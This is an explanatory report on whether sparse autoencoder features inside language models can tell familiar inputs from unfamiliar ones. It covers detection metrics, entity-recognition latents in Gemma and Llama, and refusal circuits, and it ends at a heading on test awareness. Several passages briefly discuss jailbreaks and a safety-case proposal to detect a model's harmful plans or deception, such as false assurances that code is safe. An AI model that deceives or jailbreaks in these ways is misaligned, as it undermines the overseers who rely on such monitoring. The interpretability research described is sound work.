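# Whether sparse autoencoder features can distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs inside language models

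## What do "in distribution", "out of distribution" and "sparse autoencoder" mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers call an input *in distribution* if it resembles the training text and *out of distribution*, or OOD, if it doesn't. An OOD input might contain odd spellings or concern a subject that the training text didn't cover. Models tend to be less reliable on OOD inputs, so a system that could detect them could decline to answer or ask a person for help.

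A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, which may contain information about whether the text is familiar. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few parts from a large set. Some researchers have proposed using SAEs to find that information.

### Distribution and reference distribution

In statistics, a distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, which here is a text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a study of text classifiers, describes the detection problem as deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution p as the training examples. We can't observe p directly because the training corpus is only a sample from it, and almost any text could in principle have come from almost any distribution, even if the probability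 is tiny. "In distribution" and "out of distribution" therefore mean likely and unlikely to have come from p.

A rare input is not necessarily out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OOD inputs from outliers, which may come from a rarely sampled region of the training distribution itself. For example, a medieval land charter is rare in a web corpus but still in distribution for a model trained on that corpus.

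The larger difficulty is choosing the distribution p, because whether a text is OOD depends on that choice. Juliet's balcony speech from *Romeo and Juliet* is ordinary for a model trained on the web, which holds a great many copies of it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) treats Shakespeare as OOD for a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. For a bank's customer-service assistant, the speech would be off-topic even if the underlying model could recite it.

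An input is "out of distribution" only relative to a reference distribution, the body of text it is compared with. The reference may be the model's pretraining data, its post-training data (the smaller set of examples developers later use to shape its behaviour), the permitted domain of an application, or the SAE's training text, which may differ from the model's. The same input can be in distribution relative to one of these and out of distribution relative to another. Suresh and colleagues make this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. They say that the meaning of these prompts is in distribution for the base model, but that safety post-training may have included few examples like them.

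Some papers use a much narrower reference distribution. In one task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a model is told to pretend that it does not know the Harry Potter books. Prompts that quote 10 to 64 words of a book count as in distribution, and prompts that quote 128 words count as OOD. Web training data contains many passages of 128 words, so the reference distribution must be the task's own prompts. Other papers define a shift more broadly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes changes of goals, tools or safety policy.

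### Changes of form and changes of content

A text can change in how it is written, as with typos or verse, or in what it is about. For classifiers, Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift by their effect on labels. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels, while a semantic shift introduces classes that the model never learned. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* makes a similar distinction for text, using "background" instead of "covariate". Going from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, since the words of praise carry over while "book" replaces "movie". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

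Both definitions assume a fixed set of labels, which a language model doesn't have. It predicts the next piece of text, and a change of style also changes what comes next. *OODBench* (2026) makes a related point about web-trained models that handle images and text, whose categories are so open-ended that the boundary between in and out of distribution becomes "ill-defined". For language models, the distinction between style and content is probably best used as a rough description of how researchers built a test set. For example, adding typos to a children's story doesn't change the plot, and switching to a clause of contract law in clean modern prose is mainly a change of content. Juliet's speech differs from TinyStories in both style and content, so it is a poor test of which one a detector picks up.

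Shifts also differ in size. Near-OOD inputs resemble the normal ones in some way, while far-OOD inputs are more distinct. If TinyStories is the normal data, a story with an occasional misspelling is near-OOD and a page of computer code is far-OOD.

### How researchers judge a detector

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to classify the input as in-distribution or OOD. If high scores mean OOD, the true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

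Suresh and colleagues measured the trade-off between detecting corrupted text and wrongly flagging clean text. They used their small TinyStories model and an SAE to score clean stories and stories with typos in 80% of the words. With the threshold set two standard deviations above the mean score of normal text, they detected 99.8% of the corrupted samples and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, they wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the clean samples but detected only 88.6% of the corrupted ones.

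Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold (the ROC curve) and measuring the area under the curve (the AUROC). This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a false positive rate of 2.3% produces about 23 false alarms for every correct one, even if its AUROC is high. The AUROC is often reported alongside the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

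A detector's AUROC also depends on which two datasets are compared, so a detector that does very well on a change of domain may do poorly on a change of topic. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, with a classifier's confidence in its chosen label. For a change of domain, with short film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews of businesses as the OOD set, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence only 0.575. For a change of topic, with the five most frequent categories of a news dataset as the reference and the other 36 as the OOD set, perplexity reached 0.602 and confidence 0.789.

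### Why training membership does not settle it

A text can be in distribution even if the model never saw it in training. For example, a new story in the style of TinyStories is in distribution for the TinyStories model. For models trained on web text, telling whether a particular text was in the training data has also proved hard.

Most developers keep their training corpora private. When a corpus is open, searching it can help establish whether it contains a given document. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) collected 1,000 recent scientific papers and used the tracing tool OLMoTrace to verify that the open Dolma 3 training mix did not contain them. But a corpus can include much of a document's wording without including the document itself. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) examined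 documents held out of the Pile, another open training corpus. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training portion, compared with 76.9% for GitHub code.

Researchers who don't have the training corpus use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour (usually its prediction error, or loss) whether a text was in its training set. Duan and colleagues ran five such tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and no AUROC exceeded 0.6 outside the GitHub data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did somewhat better with far more compute, training over 4,000 comparison models to calibrate its test, but its AUROC still stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Repetition explains part of this weak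 performance. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that the loss signal did not change, beyond noise, between texts that occur once in the training data and texts that occur up to 1,000 times.

Some earlier membership tests had looked far more successful. Duan and colleagues traced this to test sets whose non-members were newer than the members, so the tests were detecting a shift between two periods of writing. This suggests that a difference between two populations of text can be detectable even when the history of a single document is not, and so the weakness of membership tests does not count against OOD detection. That weakness does leave researchers without firm labels for web-trained models, which is why Suresh and colleagues began with TinyStories. A model trained on these GPT-4 stories should have seen practically no typos, whereas a web-trained model has likely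 seen many.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, integer codes that usually stand for words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from a token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This updated vector is called the residual stream. Most SAE work on unfamiliar text examines its value after a given layer, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a 100-token passage produces 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each layer.

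The individual neurons of a network are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once.

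### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE attempts to undo this packing. It takes the activation x of one token at one layer, and its first half, the encoder, computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a pattern, and its product with x measures how strongly the pattern is present. The vector b shifts each result up or down, and the function ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The entries of z are the *latents*. They far outnumber the entries of x: the SAE that Suresh and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents for 4,096 numbers. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation:

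x̂ = Dz

Each column of D is a direction of length one, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent. If only latents 12 and 907 are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is three times column 12 plus half of column 907. (Many versions also add a constant vector.) Training adjusts W, b and D over a large number of activations to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

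The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths (none is negative) multiplied by a chosen constant λ. The penalty makes training favour descriptions that need few latents. Without it, an autoencoder with this many latents could copy x almost perfectly and reveal nothing about its structure. The columns have unit length because, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) points out, the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

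Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, which leaves up to 35% unexplained even on ordinary text. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

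The L1 penalty discourages active latents but does not cap their number, so the active-latent count (L0) varies from token to token. A top-k SAE instead keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the count in advance. Suresh and colleagues use only L1 SAEs because their score for unfamiliar input uses both the count and the reconstruction error.

### A latent is not yet a feature

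Much of the literature calls the latents "features", which implicitly assumes that they correspond to something the model itself represents. In the stricter sense, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, perhaps as a direction in activation space. A latent is a unit of a separate network trained afterwards. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of something real.

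SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different sets of latents, which makes it harder to treat each latent as a part of the model. The labels given to latents can also mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analysed 40 latents in Google's Gemma-2-9B that were more active on reasoning text than on other text, and none met its criteria for genuine reasoning behaviour. A language model made those judgements, so the exact count is less trustworthy than the general warning about labels.

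Templeton and colleagues accept an interpretation of a latent only if the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and changing the latent's strength changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Suppose a latent in the TinyStories model is active throughout Juliet's speech and inactive on every children's story. It might track unfamiliarity, or it might equally track the words "thou" and "thy". To tell which, we would need to test it on unfamiliar text without those words.

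## What exactly is being claimed, and why might it be true of ordinary text?

The idea that a language model carries information about whether its input is unfamiliar covers three different claims. The *separability claim* is that activations differ enough between inputs in and out of the model's training distribution for an outside method to tell them apart. The *representation claim* is that the model has a familiarity feature, whose value tracks whether the input is in that distribution. The *use claim* is that later computation in the model uses this feature, for example to make predictions less confident. Evidence for a weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence of a stronger one.

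### Evidence for each claim

Separability is easy to achieve. A *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained on labeled activations, could separate children's stories from computer code in almost any network, because activations contain information about the tokens and code is full of brackets and semicolons. This would probably work even in a network with random weights.

The main SAE result on text so far also supports only separability. Suresh and colleagues counted the distinct latents active over a story at layer 6 of their TinyStories model, and found nearly 30% more when every word contained a typo. They avoided relying on any particular latent, which makes the measure more stable across SAEs. But a total over thousands of latents doesn't show that the model has a feature for unfamiliarity.

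The direction a probe learns may not match any feature the model represents, even if the probe is very accurate. *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of forum posts, illustrates this with a feature for whether a statement is true. Suppose this feature has direction θₜ and an unrelated feature has direction θᵤ, 60 degrees away. Changes in the unrelated feature then also move activations along θₜ, which makes θₜ a noisy guide to truth. With no other noise, the best classifier uses a direction perpendicular to θᵤ and 30 degrees from θₜ. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones recovers θₜ only if the two features are uncorrelated. Familiarity is correlated with many other things, such as spelling and subject matter, so neither method is sure to find the familiarity direction.

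A single latent that was active on typos, contract law and computer code but inactive on clean children's stories would be better evidence for representation. If setting this latent to zero left the model's predictions unchanged, the claim that the model uses this information would still lack support, because a network can contain information that no later layer uses.

The use claim would be supported if removing the latent's contribution made the model's predictions more confident on contract law but changed them little on a children's story. Broader interventions are harder to interpret. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its latents on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average values on unsuccessful ones. About 90% of the previously successful jailbreaks in a held-out set then failed. The effect is large, but it doesn't isolate the role of familiarity, because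 the training changed many latents at once and targeted the pattern that accompanies refusal.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can mislead in a similar way. One steering method made a model more truthful on a test of common misconceptions, but the AI safety researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill suspected that much of the gain came from a more careful and hesitant style. The model could adopt that style without having a clean "truthfulness" direction. A direction that makes a model hedge might likewise be a direction for cautious style.

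### Why ordinary text matters

The representation claim is most interesting if it holds for ordinary text, the kind that the model and the SAE are trained on. How familiar this text is to the model plausibly varies a lot. A web corpus contains famous names and names that occur only once, clean paragraphs and garbled tables, football results and the taxonomy of mosses. If the model represents this variation, an SAE could learn a latent for it without any OOD examples. That latent might also be active on new kinds of input, in which case developers wouldn't need to collect examples of every anomaly in advance.

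What counts as ordinary depends on the SAE's training text as well as the model's. Suresh and colleagues trained their TinyStories SAEs on the same 650 million tokens as the model, so both had seen practically no typos. Their SAE for Llama was trained by the company Goodfire on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Those conversations surely contain plenty of typos, so a typo latent in that SAE would reveal little about how it handles new kinds of input. It would be much more informative to find a latent in the TinyStories SAE that was weakly active on the rarer names in clean stories and strongly active on typos.

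### The objection that an SAE cannot learn what it never sees

An SAE seems unable to have a latent for an anomaly that its training data doesn't contain, because a decoder column lowers the loss only by helping to reconstruct activations from that data. If no training text concerns contract law, a column for contract law never lowers the reconstruction error, so nothing in training would produce it.

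Goldowsky-Dill makes the same point about a proposed safety case, an argument that a particular model is safe to deploy. The proposal relies on finding features such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. He writes that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, generally "only learns features that actually occur on some inputs". Under the proposal, the developer would withdraw a model if such a feature were active more than a handful of times, so normal use can't supply enough examples. He suggests looking elsewhere, such as in the base model or in transcripts of harmful behaviour, and hoping that the features transfer.

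Goldowsky-Dill is more optimistic about features that also occur in harmless settings. A model may lie while playing a dishonest car salesman, and a deception latent learned from such examples might also be active when the model gives a false assurance that some code is safe. He adds that researchers would still have to check this transfer empirically. The argument for a familiarity latent is similar. The important case is a new kind of input, and a latent learned from harmless examples such as rare names and odd formats might also be active there.

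This transfer depends on the model representing different kinds of unfamiliarity in a partly shared way. If rare names move activations in one direction and broken formatting moves them in another, the SAE may learn a separate latent for each, and neither would necessarily be active on legal prose. The SAE's loss would also have to favour such a feature. The L1 penalty is lower for latents that are usually zero, so a latent for unfamiliarity would add less to the loss than one for familiarity, which would be active on almost every token. If familiarity instead varies smoothly across all text, the SAE might spread it over several latents or fail to capture it.

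Another reply to the objection is that a missing latent should cause poor reconstruction. An SAE with no latent for contract law should reconstruct activations from text about it badly, and a detector could use the error as a warning. This seems right, but the argument doesn't depend on sparsity. A conventional autoencoder, which compresses activations through a narrow layer, should also reconstruct unusual ones badly and may be easier to train. A large error means that the SAE has lost a lot of information about the activation, but that information may not matter to the model. The error is also a property of the SAE, so it supports the separability claim but has no bearing on the representation claim.

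An SAE might also reveal an anomaly through an unusual combination of existing latents. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested something close to this on images. They trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers, using only the classifiers' training data (ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs). For each class they stored the average pattern of latents, then scored a new image by how closely its latents matched the average for the classifier's predicted class. With one classifier, a vision transformer, the AUROC averaged 0.924 across eight sets of images outside ImageNet's classes. It was 0.986 for handwritten digits but only 0.726 for SSB-Hard, whose categories are close to ImageNet's.

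The training data for these SAEs didn't include the anomalies, so the objection doesn't refute the separability claim. It is stronger against the representation claim, because the method can match a whole pattern of latents without any one of them representing unfamiliarity. The method also needs a list of classes, which a language model doesn't have.

All of these replies assume that an unusual situation produces unusual activations. But a model might behave badly in a new setting while its activations remain ordinary, and an SAE would then show nothing unusual.

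### Why training might produce a familiarity feature

The best argument for a familiarity feature comes from the way language models learn. The training loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so misplaced confidence increases the loss. Suppose 100 continuations are equally likely because the text is about an obscure person. A model that gives each of them a probability of 1% has an average loss of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives 90% to one of them and divides the rest equally has an average loss of 6.8.

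Training rewards a model for spreading its predictions when it lacks the relevant facts. The model could do this efficiently with a shared feature for "little is known about this", which later layers could use across many subjects. Latents that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't would fit this argument well. Such a feature would be useful on ordinary training text, so the argument doesn't require the model to have seen out-of-distribution inputs.

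The weak point is that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different. "My favourite colour is" is a familiar phrase with several likely continuations. A long random password is unfamiliar, but if the text repeats it, the second copy is easy to predict. The loss rewards a model for representing uncertainty, and unfamiliarity is only one cause of uncertainty. A feature that seemed to track familiarity on rare names could actually track uncertainty, and testing it on these two examples would help show which it tracks.

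### Why it might not

Training directly rewards good behaviour only on inputs that occur in the training data, so a feature that tracks unfamiliarity on rare names may do something arbitrary on a kind of text absent from that data.

Li and colleagues make a related argument about detectors that measure how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training. These detectors can miss OOD inputs whose activations are typical. Only a few dimensions of the activations help distinguish in-distribution from OOD inputs, and a model usually can't learn which ones without OOD examples. The argument concerns supervised models trained only on in-distribution data. Web pretraining data is far more varied, which weakens the argument for inputs that resemble some rare part of the corpus, though it still applies to inputs that resemble none of it.

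A model might also make less confident predictions on strange text without having any feature for familiarity. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often converge towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a language model, the equivalent would be predicting tokens according to how common they are overall. This could happen because the parts of the computation that depend on the input become weaker, so the constant terms dominate. Less confident predictions on strange text are therefore weak evidence for the use claim.

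### Is unfamiliarity only missing familiarity?

In image recognition, the *familiarity hypothesis* is that standard classifiers detect new kinds of object mainly by the absence of familiar features. A classifier gives each class k a score Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and wₖⱼ is its weight for that class. A new kind of object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so even its highest score tends to be low.

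Experiments on images provide direct evidence for this. In a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about ten features had a strength above 1 on images of those classes, compared with about six on images of the other four. In a test with different photographs, the AUROC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. The blurred objects still belonged to known classes but had lost the features that made them recognisable.

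If the familiarity hypothesis holds for language models, a detector could separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs even if no feature represents unfamiliarity. It would only be measuring how weak the familiar features are in total. But a network can also represent that weakness as a feature. A unit that computes ReLU(b − Σⱼzⱼ), where the zⱼ are the activations of the familiar features and b is a positive constant, is active only when their sum falls below b. The hypothesis makes such a unit unnecessary for detection but doesn't rule it out. Whether a language model has one probably depends on whether it helps predict ordinary text.

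The evidence that the hypothesis carries over to text is mixed. Suresh and colleagues found an increase in active latents, which goes against it. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found a pattern closer to the one in images. They measured how concentrated each activation was by the share of its total squared size that lies in its largest 10% of coordinates. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, this share rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems. Difficulty is not the same as unfamiliarity, but they also trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. As that model mastered its training data, its activations spread over more coordinates on familiar inputs but stayed comparatively concentrated on less familiar ones.

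These two results may be compatible. Jin and colleagues measured the activation's own coordinates and found a weaker, less consistent effect in middle layers. Suresh and colleagues counted SAE latents at layer 6 of 8 in the small model and layer 19 of 32 in Llama. Describing an activation concentrated in a few coordinates can still take many latents. Their count also includes every latent above zero, whereas the CIFAR-10 result concerns strong features and doesn't hold at the lowest thresholds. Unfamiliar text might therefore weaken the familiar latents while making many others faintly active. Counting only strong latents would test this.

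Missing familiarity is also a less reliable signal in text than in images, because a strange sentence usually consists of familiar words, while a photograph of a new animal may contain few familiar features. Even with images, classifiers tend to give confident but wrong labels to new categories that closely resemble known ones. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. A biography of an invented politician, written in a standard encyclopedia style, could activate nearly all of the usual latents. To flag it, a model would need to represent that it has no facts about this person, since familiar features might not weaken overall.

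## Do language models already show internal signals of what they know and what setting they are in?

Some language models have an internal signal that roughly tracks whether they hold facts about a person, which is probably the best evidence so far for a familiarity feature on ordinary text. A model's confidence about the next token and its signal for whether a prompt looks like a test are also related to familiarity, but less closely than they first appear.

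### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

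They then examined the last token of each name. For each latent, they subtracted how often it was active on known entities from how often it was active on unknown ones. A latent active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known films would score 0.6 for films. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so one that worked only for films would rank low. The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity latent was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A second latent, for known entities, was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

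The SAEs came from a public collection trained on the base models with pretraining text. Such text mentions many people and places that a model has no facts about, so for names, the objection that an SAE can't learn about inputs missing from its training data doesn't apply. The latents also worked on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. A repeat of the search in Llama 3.1 8B found latents that were active on 76% and 13.4%, respectively.

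The individual latents are only moderately good detectors. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents on 800 held-out entities and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that token predictability alone can't explain the known-entity and unknown-entity latents. "Submarine" is easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise", so the latents might simply have tracked that difference. To test this, they correlated each latent's activation on web text with the probability the model had given to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent.

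This test is weaker than it looks for the known-entity latent, because the latent was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and something so rare can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all tokens. If we treat the latent as either on or off, the correlation is r = d√(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of tokens on which it is active and d is how much more predictable those tokens are than the rest, in standard deviations. With r = 0.067 and f = 0.006, d is nearly 0.9, a large difference. The known-entity latent may therefore partly track predictability. The result for the unknown-entity latent is more reliable.

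Even taken at face value, these latents fall short of a familiarity feature, because their labels record whether the model can answer questions about a name, not whether the name is in the training distribution. A village could appear in thousands of weather tables without the model being able to recall its population. The models released with *LMEnt* (2025) have a pretraining corpus annotated to show where it mentions each entity, so researchers could use them to compare a latent's activity with how often the name appears in that corpus.

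The latents are also narrow. The search excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens, to keep the results specific to names. A latent for general familiarity would be active on most ordinary text, so this search could not have found one. A latent for general unfamiliarity could have passed the filter, but the tests used only names, so they don't show whether the unknown-entity latent is also active on a misspelled verb or a clause of contract law.

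### What changes when researchers edit the latents

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction to the activations, from the last token of the name onwards, the model refused to answer nearly every question. Adding the known-entity direction made it slightly less likely to refuse, and in one example it invented details about Wilson Brown. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

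The edits may work by changing how the model retrieves facts. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced that attention, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve the facts.

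The steering added a direction about twice as long as the activation itself, so the effect may not reflect anything the model does with ordinary input. Che and Li reproduced the result on 400 new questions, raising the share of answers in which the model declined or professed ignorance from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the latent near the top of its natural range, and only at the last token of the name, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Pushing the latent far beyond its natural range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

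They also swapped the unknown-entity latent's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving the known entity its partner's value reproduced 12% of the normal difference in behaviour, and the reverse swap removed 7%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. To test the known-entity latent, they used games and other items with two names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

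Information about familiarity therefore does seem to be present at that token and to affect behaviour, but the single latent captures little of it. A direction found without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation for known entities from the average for unknown ones, did better in some tests. In Gemma, removing the difference along this direction eliminated 61% of the normal contrast in behaviour, while installing it reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it eliminated only 7%, while installing it reproduced 89%. Such a direction also picks up anything else that differs between famous and obscure names, so these results are not clean evidence for familiarity either.

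The tests at one token may understate how much the models use the latents. Che and Li checked this with a direction that controls refusals of instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by about 5 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The earlier weight edit also acted everywhere, which could explain its large effect, but it could also have disturbed other computations that share the direction. For now, the entity latents are fairly good evidence for the representation claim about names but weak evidence for the use claim.

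### A default refusal that known names suppress

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, seems to decline to answer by default. The evidence comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse units to rebuild the outputs of a model's layers. Researchers can use these units to trace which parts of the computation strengthen or weaken others on a single prompt.

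When the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" units is active, apparently on any prompt in the form of a conversation with an assistant. Units for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and these units also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, units related to him activate a "known answer" group, which inhibits the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

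Most of the interventions fit this account. Strengthening the "known answer" group on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening the same group on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name units was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the edits that worked had to be large compared with the units' natural values. The doubt about the Gemma steering results applies here too.

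The circuit resembles the unit ReLU(b − Σⱼzⱼ) from the discussion of the familiarity hypothesis. The default tendency corresponds to b, and the known-name units correspond to the zⱼ that reduce it. If this account is right, a language model can produce an active signal when familiarity is missing. However, the behaviour at the end of the circuit comes from post-training. Without the conversation format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

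Recognising a name is also different from knowing the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" units were weakly active on his name, and weakening them a lot eventually made the model decline to answer. The units appear to have responded to the familiar person, even though the question needed a specific fact about him.

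*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found this gap on a larger scale in Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It compared famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. It measured how widely activity was spread over a layer's neurons just before the answer began, without using an SAE. This measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 in every model. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19.

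The signal also had almost no visible effect on whether the models declined to answer. The 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, including the invented ones, contained two refusals and one hedged reply. Later layers might still use the signal less visibly, for example by spreading probability over more possible answers. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B between representing whether a question has an answer and declining to answer it.

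### Confidence about the next token

A coin toss, like a favourite colour, is familiar but unpredictable. After "the coin landed on", a good model gives "heads" and "tails" about half the probability each. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σₜ p(t | x) ln p(t | x)

where x is the text so far and the sum runs over every possible next token t. For the coin, H is about 0.69. More training on coin tosses would make x more familiar without lowering H.

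Entropy combines uncertainty from chance, as in a coin toss, with uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs, so a component that responds to entropy or controls it may not distinguish between the two.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied two kinds of component in the last layer that adjust a model's confidence. The first, *entropy neurons*, work through a step called normalisation. Leaving out some constants, a model computes its scores for the next token as

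scores = Wx / s

where x is now the final activation, s is the standard deviation of its entries and W is a matrix with one row per token. An entropy neuron adds a vector n to x for which Wn is close to zero. This hardly changes Wx, but it makes s larger, and so all the scores shrink by the same factor. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If s doubles, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 73%. The model's first choice stays the same, but it is less confident.

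To test this account in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they held individual neurons at their average values and measured how much the prediction error changed. They then repeated this with s held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the second effect was much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the first, so most of their influence passes through the normalisation step. They found similar neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

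Entropy neurons would make a poor detector of unfamiliar text. In one case study, they lowered the model's confidence on repeated sequences, where the next token is usually easy to predict because the same sequence appeared earlier in the text. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a way to limit the large loss from a confident mistake.

The second kind, *token-frequency neurons*, is more relevant to unfamiliar input. They raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from one based only on token frequency, which is roughly the prediction models make when they are very uncertain. These neurons offer another possible explanation for the drift towards a constant prediction on inputs far from the training data, which is that the model actively moves its prediction there. To support the use claim, though,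 we would need to know that unfamiliarity drives these neurons.

The search for these neurons used the model's weights and the effects of changing neurons, without an SAE. Ferrando and colleagues found an SAE latent that seems to track uncertainty in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Its value just before the answer separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. On web text, it was most active in passages about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It might represent the topic of missing information as much as the model's own lack of information, and a children's story full of typos would not involve that topic.

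### Whether a prompt looks like a test

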